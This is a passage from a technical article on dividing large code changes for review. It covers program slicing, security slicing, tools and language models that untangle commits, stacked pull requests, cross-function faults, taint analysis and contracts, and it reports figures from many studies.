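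Dynamic slices are usually much shorter because they leave out everything that did not run, but this can also remove the cause of a fault. Suppose a mistake elsewhere leaves `is_member` false for a member, so the program charges the full price. Line 3 never runs, so under the usual definition the dynamic slice contains only lines 1 and 4. It omits the condition that sent the program the wrong way, which a static backward slice would include.

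A thin slice leaves out conditions and code that only locates the object that stores a value. Here it omits line 2, so the reviewer learns that the discount is either 0 or 20 but not who gets which. A thin slice is fine for finding out where a strange number came from but poor for checking a permission, because that check depends on seeing the condition.

*Sliced Slices* (Kumar, Sanyal and Khedker, 2014) divides the backward slice more carefully. The *control slice* contains the statements that determine whether the program reaches the criterion. The *data slice* contains the statements that determine the value there, assuming the program reaches it. If the program calls `invoice()` only after checking that the goods are in stock, the stock check is in the control slice for the amount due but not in the data slice. Line 2 of `rate()` stays in the data slice because it determines which value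 of `r` reaches line 4.

A reviewer who wants to know what must be true before the program issues a refund needs the control slice, and one checking the refund amount needs the data slice. In more than half of the cases Kumar and colleagues measured, the data slice was smaller than a tenth of the program.

### Why tools cannot find the smallest slice

Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. His argument works for a function like this one, where `g()` can be any code that doesn't involve `x`.

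```python
def f(x):
    if x > 0:
        g()
        x = 1
    else:
        x = 2
    return x
```

A slice on the value of `x` that `f()` returns has to keep the line `x = 1` if `g()` eventually finishes, since without it the function would return the wrong value for positive inputs. If `g()` runs forever, no run reaches that line. The definition of a slice only concerns runs that finish, so the smallest slice leaves the line out. A tool that always found the smallest slice would therefore reveal whether any given `g()` finishes. Deciding that is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it in general.

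Slicing tools err on the side of keeping too much code. They keep a statement whenever the graph contains a chain of dependences from it to the criterion, even if no run follows that chain.

A slice only has to match the original program on runs that finish. If `invoice()` contained an endless loop that didn't affect the price, a slice could therefore leave it out. The reviewer would see a function that returns the right amount, while the real program would hang.

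Tools also have to handle code whose source is unavailable, such as some libraries. Weiser's rule was to assume that a function in such code reads and changes every variable it can access, which makes slices safer but larger. If the first line of `invoice()` had passed the whole customer object to an unknown library, the tool would have to keep that line, because the library might change `is_member`.

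Many practical tools are less cautious, and any gaps in the call graph they use carry over to the slice. If `invoice()` looks up its discount function in a table and the tool can't trace the lookup, the slice for the amount due omits the discount function.

### How large slices are

In *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007), Binkley, Gold and Harman computed every possible slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines each. The average slice from their most precise slicer contained just under a third of the program. When they ignored which function had made each call, as Weiser's method does, slices grew by 50 percent, to almost half the program.

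If the average of a third held, a reviewer with one question about one value would have to read about 45,000 lines of a 136,000-line program, or more than 300,000 lines of a million-line program. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the statements in a slice were there because of conditions that decide whether the program reaches the criterion, and had no part in computing the value itself. This is why their data slices could be so much smaller.

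Anyone who reads several slices also reads some of the same code more than once. The slices of Weiser's student compilers overlapped heavily because most parts of a compiler depend on one another. They were also scattered, averaging about 12 consecutive statements before a gap. Slices are therefore a poor way to divide a large codebase among reviewers. They work better for checking a few important values after a team has divided the code in some other way.

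### Security slicing

A narrower question gives a smaller slice. *Security Slicing for Auditing Common Injection Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a slicer that Thomé, Shar and two colleagues at the University of Luxembourg built for injection attacks. In an *injection* attack, someone types text into a web form, and the program treats that text as part of a command. For example, a login page might insert the user's password between quotation marks in a database query. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true, and the query will then match every account.

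Their tool, JoanAudit, works on Java web applications. It lists 74 operations that bring in outside data (*sources*) and 58 that an attacker could misuse (*sinks*). For each sink it finds, it uses an existing slicer, Joana, to compute the chop from all the sources to that sink. JoanAudit removes code at several stages.

Before it computes the chops, the tool replaces 62 library functions with empty placeholders, because Thomé and colleagues considered those functions either irrelevant to injection or safe. It drops any sink that no source can reach, then every path on which a function cleans the input in a way that suits the sink, for example by encoding the quotation marks. A function that protects one query language doesn't count for another. Finally, the tool repairs some simple faults by inserting a cleaning function and removes the repaired paths from the auditor's report.

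A security slice includes the conditions along the path from a source to a sink, while *taint analysis* usually traces only whether data from the source can reach the sink. In an example from Thomé and colleagues, a program converts an employee's number from text to an integer and checks it before putting it in a query. Malicious text would fail the conversion, so the query is safe, but a tool that followed only the data would report a vulnerability.

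Thomé and colleagues tested JoanAudit on 43 programs from nine web applications, with about 153,000 lines of code. Its slices were 76 percent smaller on average than Joana's chops. The tool emptied 115 of the 154 chops, leaving 39 slices for a person to read, and one of these exposed a previously unreported vulnerability. It took about 27 seconds per application on a laptop. Thomé and colleagues concluded that an auditor would need to read only about 1 percent of the code.

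That 1 percent is less impressive than it sounds because it is a share of all nodes in the dependence graphs, which include library code. Replacing the library functions with placeholders removed 85 percent of the nodes, most of which an auditor would probably never have read. The security slices make up about 7 percent of the remaining nodes. The 76 percent reduction, from about 4 percent of all nodes to 1 percent, is measured against Joana's ordinary chops, which were already fairly small. An ordinary backward slice would have been a much larger starting point.

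The researchers inspected all 154 chops and the 39 slices by hand and found nothing important missing. However, they were checking their own tool, and they did not test whether it helped auditors find more vulnerabilities or work faster. Of the 39 slices, 21 came from one of the nine applications, WebGoat, a teaching program with deliberate vulnerabilities.

The tool's lists also limit what a team can conclude from an empty report. If a program receives data through an operation that isn't on the list of sources, JoanAudit won't trace that data, and if a function on the safe list has a flaw, the auditor won't see the flaw. Users can extend the lists, but they have to know what to add. Even a perfect report would cover only injection, so the code it leaves out could still delete files or leak passwords in some other way.

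### Slices that language models compute

Conventional slicers need a complete program in a language they support, and building the graph can take a long time. A language model can read incomplete code in almost any language, so researchers have tried asking models for the slice directly.

*Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 100 short Java programs that solved programming puzzles. The researchers produced the reference slices with conventional slicers and checked them by hand. The best model, GPT-4o, was 61 percent accurate on static slices and 60 percent on dynamic ones. It failed most often on complicated control flow, such as nested conditions and loops. Better prompts, or feedback on what had gone wrong, raised its accuracy on static slices by about 4 percentage points.

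*SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) got better results from the same model by dividing the work among three agents. The first starts with the function that contains the criterion, proposes a slice, and then brings in the functions that the slice calls until there are no more to add. The second looks for irrelevant and missing statements, and the third repairs the slice. Checking and repairing can continue for up to five rounds. On real Python projects, the first agent alone found 40 percent of the statements that belonged in the slice, and all three together found 69 percent.

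They tested the system on 2,200 programs for which eight annotators had worked out the correct slices by hand. Of these, 2,000 were puzzle solutions of about 30 lines. SliceMate's slice matched the correct one exactly for 69 percent of the Python puzzle solutions and 54 percent of the Java ones. The other 200 programs came from real projects and averaged about 2,100 statements. Exact matches on these fell to 2 percent for Python and 6 percent for Java.

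Exact match is a harsh test for a long slice because one wrong statement fails it. Precision and recall are more informative. On the real projects, about 90 percent of the statements SliceMate selected belonged in the slice, but it missed almost a third of the statements that belonged there. A reviewer would waste little time on irrelevant code but would miss some relevant code, and the slice would not show where the gaps were.

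Conventional tools did worse on the same projects. JavaSlicer, which uses a system dependence graph, had a recall of only 37 percent, even though the method is supposed to keep too much rather than too little. Chang and colleagues attribute this to dependences between functions that the tools failed to follow. The annotators may have had a narrower idea of a slice than Binkley, Gold and Harman. The annotators' slices averaged about 112 statements, roughly 5 percent of the program, compared with a third in the earlier study. Measured against these smaller slices, a slicer that keeps everything it can't rule out would have low precision, but this does not explain the low recall.

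SliceMate's slices were also more useful for finding bugs than you might expect from its recall. Each of the real projects contained a recorded bug, and the slices started from the test that failed because of it. They included at least one faulty statement for more than 90 percent of the bugs, and every faulty statement for 84 percent of the Java bugs and 71 percent of the Python ones.

Both studies used GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and they probably compute slices better than these figures suggest. This is uncertain, though, because the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 still missed calls in programs of about five functions, and a missed call usually leaves part of the slice out.

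A team that has both a model and a conventional slicer could give reviewers every statement that appears in either slice. This can only raise recall, and a false dependence from the model just gives the reviewer some extra code to read.

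## Separating one large change into smaller ones

Call graphs and slices divide code by how its parts affect each other when the program runs. Reviewers often need to divide a large pull request by purpose instead, because developers and agents tend to do several jobs in one change.

Suppose a pull request to the billing program renames the variable `t` to `subtotal`, corrects the discount for wholesalers and adds gift vouchers. The renaming is a *refactoring*, an edit that reorganizes code without changing what it does, so every bill should stay the same. The discount fix should change only wholesalers' bills. The vouchers are a new feature, so the reviewer also has to ask whether the shop wants them. An edited line that changes a member's bill is a mistake if it belongs to the refactoring, but may be intended if it belongs to the voucher code. The reviewer can't judge the line without knowing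 its purpose, but the diff groups edits by file.

Researchers call such a change *tangled*, and separating it by purpose *untangling*. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 11 to 40 percent of commits are tangled. Tangling also makes a change harder to undo, since a team that reverted it to withdraw the vouchers would lose the fix for wholesalers too. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment with 28 developers in which splitting changes led to fewer wrongly reported issues.

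### ClusterChanges

*Helping Developers Help Themselves* (Barnett et al., 2015) describes ClusterChanges, an untangling tool built at Microsoft. It relies on the observation that when programmers add or change a function, they usually also edit the code that uses it. The tool works in four steps.

1. It compares the old and new files and marks each *diff-region*, an unbroken run of added or changed lines. If a run crosses from one method (a function in a class) into another, the tool cuts it there.
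2. It lists the definitions in the changed files, which introduce a method, variable or type, and the uses, which refer to one.
3. It links two diff-regions if they are in the same method, if one changes a definition that the other uses, or if both use a definition that is in the changed files but that nobody edited.
4. It puts regions in the same group if a chain of links connects them.

Freire (2016), in *Automatic Decomposition of Code Review Changesets in Open Source Software Projects*, works through a Java example in which a developer fixed two methods that used a person's first name instead of the last name, and also added an age. This is a shortened version of the new file, with each diff-region labelled.

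```java
class Person {
    private String firstName;
    private String lastName;
    private int age;                                 // A: new

    public String getLastName() {
        return lastName;                             // B: was firstName
    }
    public void setLastName(String lastName) {       // C: was firstName,
        this.lastName = lastName;                    //    both lines
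    }
    public int getAge() { return age; }              // D: new
    public void setAge(int age) { this.age = age; }  // E: new
}
```

Region A defines the `age` field, and D and E use it, so the tool links A to both. B and C use the `lastName` field, which the developer didn't edit, so the tool links them to each other. Nothing connects the two sets, so the tool puts the new feature (A, D and E) in one group and the fix (B and C) in another, as a person would.

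The tool reads only the new version of each file, so it does not group deleted lines. If a pull request removed a permission check without replacing it, a reviewer who read only the groups would not see the removal.

### How developers judged the groups

Barnett and colleagues ran ClusterChanges on 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office 2013. They called a group of edits *trivial* if it was all within one method or was a single edit outside any method. Nearly 42 percent of the changes had more than one non-trivial group.

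They also interviewed 20 Microsoft developers. According to Freire, each had submitted a change within the previous three days that the tool divided into two to five non-trivial groups. Sixteen said the groups were correct and complete. Two thought all the edits belonged together, and two accepted the groups but wanted to combine some of the trivial ones. Eighteen wanted to use the tool on their next change. These are good results, but the developers were judging a division the tool had proposed, and it is easier to agree with a division than to produce one. They had also written the changes themselves, so the interviews don't show whether the groups would make sense to someone new to the code.

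Freire built a version for Java and ran it on 1,000 pull requests from ten popular open-source projects. About 22 percent of the pull requests had more than one non-trivial group. In each study, the researchers also read 50 changes with at most one such group and found no case where the tool had joined unrelated edits. But only eight of those 100 changes seemed to do more than one job, so there were few cases where the tool could have made that mistake.

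The tool more often separates edits that belong together. Freire examined 15 pull requests that it had broken into more than ten trivial groups. Some made the same name change in many unconnected methods. Others changed methods that a web framework calls, so the pull request contained no call that could link them.

### Two plausible changes and one wrong program

Separating related edits can do more harm than leaving unrelated ones together. If the pull request that changed `rate()` from 0.20 to 20 had also adjusted `invoice()` to match, splitting those two edits would have left the functions inconsistent until both were merged.

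```diff
 # discounts.py, in rate()
-    return 0.20 if customer.is_member else 0
+    return 20 if customer.is_member else 0

 # billing.py, in invoice()
-    return t * (1 - r)
+    return t * (1 - r / 100)
```

Someone could split this into two pull requests, "Return discounts as whole percentages" and "Convert the discount from a percentage". Each diff matches its title, so a reviewer could reasonably approve either, but the program is wrong if the team merges only one.

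| Edits merged | Member's bill for an order of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80 |
| `rate()` only | −1,900 |
| `invoice()` only | 99.80 |
| Both | 80 |

A negative bill would probably attract attention quickly. The bill of 99.80 could go unnoticed for longer, because it looks like an ordinary price.

The rules of ClusterChanges would split these two edits. They are in different functions, the edited line in `invoice()` uses `r`, not `rate`, and the line that connects them, `r = rate(customer)`, is unchanged. If the programmer had written `return t * (1 - rate(customer) / 100)`, the edited line would contain a use of `rate`, and the tool would keep the edits together. The grouping depends on whether the programmer stored the discount in a variable. A forward slice from the edit in `rate()` avoids this problem because it follows the value through unchanged lines.

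### What later tools add

Several newer tools use *dependence graphs*. Flexeme, for example, builds one that covers the old and new versions of the program. The graph includes unchanged statements, so a line such as `r = rate(customer)` can connect two edits. Flexeme also tracks variable names, since edits that use the same names often belong together.

Other tools use the edit history. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (2015) describes a tool trained on edits that developers made and sorted by task over four months. It predicts whether two edits belong together from evidence such as the time between them. An agent's log would usually contain this information, which a finished diff lacks.

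UTango trains a neural network to represent each edit and the code around it as a list of numbers, then groups edits whose lists are similar.

Language models can also identify the purpose of an edit, which helps when code dependencies are misleading. Zhu and colleagues give an example from shadow-maint, a project that maintains tools for user accounts. One edit corrected the declared type of a variable, and another corrected a mistyped function name in a line that used the same variable. A tool that follows dependencies would group these edits, although they fix unrelated mistakes.

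Atomizer first collects small sets of connected edits, with a short backward slice of unchanged code for context. For each set, it prompts a language model to describe what changed, how the change affects the program and why the developer made it. The model chooses a category, such as bug fix or refactoring, and writes a one-line summary. Atomizer groups sets whose category and purpose match. The model then checks each group for edits that don't fit, and Atomizer regroups them, for up to three rounds.

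Zhu and colleagues compared Atomizer with older methods on a collection of tangled C# commits, measuring the average share of changed statements that each method put in the right group.

| Method | Main signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges rules | Definitions and uses | 10.9% |
| Flexeme | Dependence graph and names | 33.0% |
| UTango | Learned similarity | 45.4% |
| HD-GNN | Learned similarity, including hidden dependencies | 50.5% |
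| Atomizer | Purpose, from a language model | 57.0% |

The result for ClusterChanges seems to conflict with the approval its groups received from 16 developers, probably because its rules leave many edits ungrouped. A developer may accept that, but it lowers the score on this measure. Atomizer used GPT-4o, and replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even the best method put more than 40 percent of the changed statements in the wrong group.

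*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) describes ColaUntangle, another system based on language models. The paper reports that ColaUntangle improves on the best earlier method by 44 percent on C# and 82 percent on Java. These are presumably relative gains, so they cannot be compared directly with the accuracies in the table.

### Artificial and real tangles

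The C# collection consists of 1,612 commits that researchers made by combining two or three real ones. A similar Java collection has more than 14,000, each made from 2 to 32 commits. Nobody has to sort the edits by hand, because the original commits show which ones belong together. But edits from unrelated commits may be easy to tell apart by their files and vocabulary, while a developer who does two tasks in one commit often edits the same files for both.

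*AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) took 800 runs of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects and combined each run into a single change. Each run had one author and at most 48 hours between commits. A simple tool that groups edits by their words and file paths did much better on comparable glued commits than on these consecutive ones.

They measured this with the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), which compares the tool's grouping with the developer's.

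```
ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)
```

S is the number of pairs of edits that both the tool and the developer put in the same group, and E is the number expected by chance. M is the average of the number of pairs the tool grouped together and the number the developer grouped together. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0. Leaving the whole change in one group also scores 0, whereas a plain percentage might count half of the statements as correct.

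The median change in the benchmark had 12 separate blocks of edits. Suppose the developer made two commits of six blocks each, and a tool moved two blocks from one commit to the other. Then S = 22, E = 30 × 34 / 66 ≈ 15.5 and M = (30 + 34) / 2 = 32, which gives an ARI of about 0.40.

The simple tool scored 0.333 higher on glued commits than on real ones, so published figures may greatly overstate accuracy on real work. However, Lin and colleagues made this comparison only for that tool. Atomizer was slightly more accurate on a small set of real commits that expert developers had sorted, with 61.6 percent for C# and 64.7 percent for Java.

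Lin and colleagues also gave the 800 changes to four coding agents. The best, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex program, had an average ARI of 0.46. GLM-5 scored 0.43, and the other two scored about 0.3. Stronger models have come out since. The agents often left unrelated edits together because they were in the same file, or put tests and configuration with the wrong change. File boundaries are a poor guide, since about 60 percent of the original commits touched at least two files, and in 35 percent of the changes at least one file contained edits from different commits.

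Two careful developers might divide the same change differently, so a split with an ARI of 0.46 could still be a useful first draft. Someone would still have to check it.

### Keeping every version runnable

If the groups become separate commits, their order matters too. Developers often use `git bisect` to find the commit that introduced a fault. It repeatedly tests a version halfway through the remaining history, which works badly if some versions don't run. The Linux kernel's guidelines therefore require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series.

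*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of dividing 131 changes written by Claude Opus 4.6 into smaller ones. Dividing them by file left a version that would not run in 27.5 percent of the resulting histories. Dividing them with an adapted version of Atomizer did so in about 26 percent.

Some edits have to stay together. For example, one edit might replace `local`, the only entry in a table of storage options, with `sqlite`, while another changes the default option from `local` to `sqlite`. With only one of these edits in place, the program looks up a name that is not in the table and stops with an error.

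The paper's own tool, RucTangle, has a language model propose an ordered series of commits, then applies them one at a time. If a version fails, the tool tries another order and then asks the model to regroup the edits, up to twice. If that also fails, it merges neighbouring commits until the version runs. This last step ensures that every version in its histories runs. It could merge everything into one commit, but the median change still became eight commits. Of the tests that passed at the end, an average of 1.7 percent broke at some point along the way, compared with 16 to 32 percent for the other methods.

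"Runnable" means that Python's test program can load the tests, even if they then fail. RucTangle would therefore accept the split discount change, because the billing program loads whether the discount is 20 or 0.20, and RucTangle doesn't use test results to revise its groups.

The descriptions generated for the groups can also be wrong. In one case, an agent had deleted line breaks that a program's help text needed, which made eight tests fail. RucTangle put the deletion in its own commit, but the commit message described the line breaks as "redundant". When Jiang and colleagues asked another model to repair the fault, it found the deleted code but kept returning to the message, and it ran out of steps without fixing anything. Such a message could also mislead a human reviewer, so it is safer to treat generated descriptions as guesses about what the edits do.

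Still, the histories were useful overall. When two models were given a history and the commit that `git bisect` had identified, their success rates at repairing faults rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent and from 30.8 to 36.0 percent. In a smaller test of four more models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the histories helped people review code.

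### Salesforce's system

Some companies already group changes this way in everyday work. *Scaling Code Reviews*, Salesforce's own account by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes Prizm, which the company built after its pull requests began to regularly exceed 1,000 lines.

Prizm divides a diff into pieces that a language model can process, but keeps files and functions intact. It forms broad groups by concept and refines them. It then builds a graph of the groups and merges those that depend on each other, share files or concern similar concepts. This can put a change to server code in the same group as the matching change to a web page, even if the two are far apart in the codebase.

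The groups and a summary appear in the pull request's description, and specific warnings appear as comments on the code. The analysis can take up to five minutes for a large pull request, so Prizm runs it in the background and stores the results.

Merging by concept might keep the two discount edits together, because both are about percentages, but it might also join unrelated edits that sound alike. Appajodu and Boyapati don't report how often Prizm's groups are right, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of the tools researchers have tested.

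### Stacked pull requests

An agent can also submit its work as a *stack*, a series of small pull requests, each building on the one before. The first branches from the main code and each later one branches from the previous one, so each diff shows only what that pull request adds. Reviewers approve the stack from the bottom up. If they ask for a correction near the bottom, the author has to update everything above it, which is tedious for a person but takes an agent little effort.

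The agent can create the stack as it works or divide the finished change. Lin and colleagues studied only dividing finished changes, because a history written during the work may record misunderstandings and abandoned attempts.

The program should be correct after every pull request in a stack, since the team may merge the first one and then delay or reject the next. Merging either of the two discount edits without the other would make the program incorrect. The simplest solution is to keep them in one pull request, but an agent could also build a safe stack by adding a temporary step.

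1. Add a function `percent()` that returns 20 for members, and leave `rate()` alone.
2. Change `invoice()` to call `percent()` and divide the result by 100.
3. Delete `rate()`.

The member's bill stays at 80 throughout. The reviewer of the second pull request sees the new call and the division by 100 in the same diff. If another file still uses `rate()`, that file fails with an error after the third pull request. Changing what `rate()` returns would instead have silently given that file the wrong discount.

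The drawback is that reviewers have to read three diffs instead of two edited lines. The first diff adds a function that nothing calls yet, so its reviewer has to read the later ones to see what the function is for. This would be excessive for the billing program. But if `rate()` had forty callers, the agent could switch them over a few at a time, and each reviewer would have a manageable number to check.

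## Faults and malicious behaviour that no single part reveals

The best evidence on how often faults span several units comes from security flaws, because public collections record many real flaws and their fixes.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme sampled 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them. They confirmed that 151 were vulnerable, but could not establish the flaw in any of them from the function's code alone. One function, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero. A reader has to see the callers to know whether that can happen.

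Other counts are lower. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 138 vulnerable functions with a summary of each flaw. The model classified 71.7 percent of them as requiring evidence from outside the function, most often from inside a function it called. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted only flaws in which the line to fix and the line that goes wrong are in different functions. These made up 24.3 percent of 769 flaws, and the path between the two lines involved 2.8 functions on average.

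The figures differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Confirming a flaw takes more context than suspecting one. For example, a reviewer can question an unchecked division without reading the callers. The discount fault is harder to catch because a reviewer sees nothing to question in either function.

### How behaviour can span units

The discount fault is a mismatched assumption at a boundary. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) describes a real one from the file server Pure-FTPd. The function `pure_strcmp()` compared two pieces of text by passing both to `pure_memcmp()`, along with the length of the first. `pure_memcmp()` then read that many characters from each, so it read past the end of the second text if that text was shorter. To notice this, a reviewer needs to see both functions, or a note that `pure_memcmp()` assumes both texts are long enough.

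To find a fault, a reviewer sometimes has to look further than the next function. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux kernel driver that used a helper function's result without checking that it existed. The helper's own code didn't show that the result could be missing. The helper called another function, which returned nothing when memory ran out.

Sensitive data can also reach a risky destination through functions that each look harmless. One function might format a customer's details, another might add the time, and a third might send text to a server. To tell whether card numbers leave the company, a reviewer needs to see the whole path or have an accurate summary of every step.

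Units that never call each other can still interact through shared state, such as a global variable, a file or a database row. For example, if a free-trial feature sets `is_member` to true and `invoice()` reads it, trial customers will get the members' discount. A reviewer needs to know every place that writes the value and the order in which those writes happen, which can vary if several parts run at the same time. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a flaw that was fixed by changing only one function, but that a reader could not identify without knowing what else might be running.

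Units can also register functions at run time, as callbacks or in tables, and a call graph may omit the resulting calls. A reviewer needs the code that reads the table and all the code that writes to it. The reviewer can also print the table from a running copy of the program.

Configuration and the build can change what a unit does without changing its source. Risse and colleagues describe a function in the image library JasPer that could write past the end of a buffer, depending on a build setting and a size defined elsewhere. The reviewer therefore needs the released version's settings, the build scripts and any files those scripts generate.

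An update to an outside package may replace thousands of lines of code but appear in the diff as one changed version number. The reviewer needs to see the exact version, the changes since the previous one, and any steps that run during installation.

Finally, a fault can come from changes merged months apart. Suppose one pull request adds a weekly sales report and sends it to an address stored in the settings, when only administrators can edit those settings. Half a year later, another pull request lets all employees edit them. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they let any employee redirect the report. To catch this, the second reviewer needs to see all the code that relies on the settings, including code that hasn't changed since the first pull request. An attacker can also create such a combination deliberately. In 2024, one spread a backdoor in the compression library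 XZ Utils over several parts of the project.

### What it costs to divide code blindly

Reviewers can't rely on the right units ending up together by chance, as simple counting shows. The figures in this example are calculations, not results from a study.

Suppose a team divides 1,000 units at random into 50 batches of 20, and a fault is visible only to someone who sees two particular units together. Each unit shares its batch with 19 of the other 999, so the probability that the two land in the same batch is 19/999, or about 1.9 percent. If the fault involves three units, the probability that all three land in the same batch is (19/999) × (18/998), or about 0.03 percent.

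The team could keep making new batches until every pair had appeared together in at least one batch. There are 499,500 pairs, and a batch of 20 covers 190. The same calculation works for groups of three.

```
pairs:    499,500 / 190        ≈   2,628.9   → at least   2,629 batches
triples:  166,167,000 / 1,140  ≈ 145,760.5   → at least 145,761 batches
```

Reviewers would have to read every unit about 53 times to cover the pairs and more than 2,900 times to cover the triples. The true minimums are slightly higher because every arrangement of the batches repeats some pairs and triples. Even with every combination covered, a reviewer who has the units involved in view may not notice the fault.

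Following dependencies takes much less work because most pairs of units are unrelated. If each unit calls five others, there are 5,000 links, about 1 percent of the number of pairs. A unit and the five it calls make a group of six, and three groups fit in a batch of 20. The team could therefore see every direct link in 334 batches.

This saving depends on the links being in the graph. If two units interact through a file, a table of functions or a build script that the tool did not trace, they will end up in the same batch only by chance. A team can add extra batches to reduce this risk, such as all the code that mentions a particular setting or all the scripts used in a release, but only for the kinds of link it has thought of.

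### Tracing data through helper functions

Taint analysis looks for one kind of cross-unit behaviour, the flow of data from a source to a sink. In this example, the source is the customer's card number and the sink is `send()`, which passes text to an outside server.

```python
def describe(customer):
    return customer.name + ", card " + customer.card

def report(text):
    send(SUPPORT_SERVER, text)

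def on_error(customer):
    message = describe(customer)
    report("Payment failed: " + message)
```

Each of the three functions is plausible on its own, but together they send card numbers to the support server. A tool can find this without copying them all into one place. It first reads the functions that the others call and writes a short summary of each.

1. For `describe()`, it marks the card number as tainted and follows it to the result. The summary is "the result contains the argument's card number".
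2. For `report()`, it marks `text` as tainted and finds that it reaches `send()`. The summary is "the argument reaches the network".
3. For `on_error()`, it applies both summaries. The card number goes into `message`, and `message` goes to the network, so the tool reports a leak.

The summaries serve the same purpose as the summary edges in a system dependence graph. The tool analyzes each function once and reuses the result at every call, however many paths lead through it. If functions call each other in a circle, the tool updates their summaries until they stop changing.

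False alarms arise because data can derive from a secret without revealing much of it. If someone fixes `describe()` to include only the last four digits, the result still depends on the card number, so the tool reports a leak unless someone lists the shortening as safe. A tool that marks whole objects, without distinguishing their fields, would also report a leak if `describe()` returned only the name. Like a slice, the tool's report may include a path that no run can take.

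Taint analysis also misses leaks, especially if the list of sinks is incomplete. Lekssays and colleagues point out that developers often write their own wrappers around sensitive functions, which makes those functions harder to detect. `report()` is such a wrapper. The tool can summarize it if it has the source, but not if it comes from a package whose source is unavailable. A 2024 paper by Li and colleagues cites an earlier finding that static security tools miss 47 to 80 percent of vulnerabilities.

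Language models can write the summaries in ordinary English and cover more than taint. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tested this on programs with and without memory faults. On one set of about 1,700 programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 153 false alarms without summaries and 96 with them, and missed no faults either way. But a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, raised more false alarms with summaries, 137 compared with 63. If a summary leaves out a condition, the mistake can spread to every function that relies on that summary.

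### Stating what each unit assumes and guarantees

A contract also summarizes a unit, but it states what the unit should do, so a reviewer can check the code against it. Here are two functions from the billing program with their contracts.

```python
def rate(customer):
    """Guarantees: 0 <= result <= 1."""
    return 20 if customer.is_member else 0

def invoice(order, customer):
    """Assumes:    no price in the order is negative.
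       Guarantees: 0 <= result <= total(order)."""
    t = total(order)
    r = rate(customer)
    return t * (1 - r)
```

The reviewer of `invoice()` reads only the guarantee of `rate()`, not its code. If r is between 0 and 1, then so is 1 − r, and t × (1 − r) is between 0 and t, so `invoice()` passes. The reviewer of `rate()` sees that 20 is greater than 1, so `rate()` fails.

Contracts would also expose the mismatch if the team had chosen whole percentages. `rate()` meets the guarantee "0 <= result <= 100", but `invoice()` must then give a sensible amount for every r up to 100, and any r above 1 makes the bill negative. The contracts force the team to choose one meaning for the number, though they don't determine which function is wrong.

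In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, reviewers check that each unit keeps its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold, and that each caller satisfies the assumptions of the functions it calls. Reviewers don't have to examine every combination of units, so the work grows with the number of units and links between them.

Units that depend on each other in a circle need more care. Suppose a billing service sends valid amounts as long as it receives valid receipts, and a payment service sends valid receipts as long as it receives valid amounts. Both statements would be true even if both services sent invalid data from the start. The usual solution is to require each service to send valid data for one step longer than it has received valid data. The first messages must then be valid because neither service has received invalid data yet, the second because the first were valid, and so on.

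Software can do the checking too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts. Dafny turns code and its contracts into logical conditions and tries to prove them automatically. A successful proof covers every input the contract allows, whereas a test covers only one.

Someone still has to write the contracts, and models have done this poorly when several functions interact. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, built 300 Dafny programs by chaining two to five functions, removed the contracts and asked 13 models to restore them. On average, 3.7 percent of the answers passed Dafny's checks, and the best model reached 7 percent with eight attempts. On earlier tests with single functions, models had passed about 58 percent of the time or more. One common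 failure was a guarantee slightly too weak to satisfy the next function's assumption, though each contract looked reasonable alone.

If a model had an independent 58 percent chance of getting each function right, it would get three right about 20 percent of the time. The actual result was much worse, although the functions in the chains were harder.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have done well on related tasks. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced contracts and annotations that passed for 98.2 percent of 110 Dafny programs of moderate complexity. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Opus 4.5 completed 94 percent of 849 proof tasks from nine Rust projects. *ConVer* (2026) uses models to write contracts for C programs. It succeeded on 82 to 96 percent of ordinary algorithms,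 but only 33 to 50 percent of a small set of programs that read security certificates and handle memory addresses directly. None of these studies repeats the test by Xu and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the original gap remains.

A proof also shows only that the code meets its contract, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. If `rate()` returned 0.5 for everyone, it would satisfy "0 <= result <= 1", but the shop would lose a lot of money. Ordinary tests help because they record what the program should do in particular cases. In the work with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tests exposed all the incorrect or incomplete contracts, though a few cases required extra tests that were meant to fail.

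### When safe parts make an unsafe program

Contracts like these describe what happens in a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that some important security rules can't be expressed as conditions on single runs.

A rule is a *trace property* if each run of a program either obeys or breaks it, regardless of the other runs. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is one, because a record of a single run can show a violation. Secrecy, as usually defined, is not a trace property. That definition, *noninterference*, requires that secret inputs make no difference to what the public can observe. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, noninterference looks like this:

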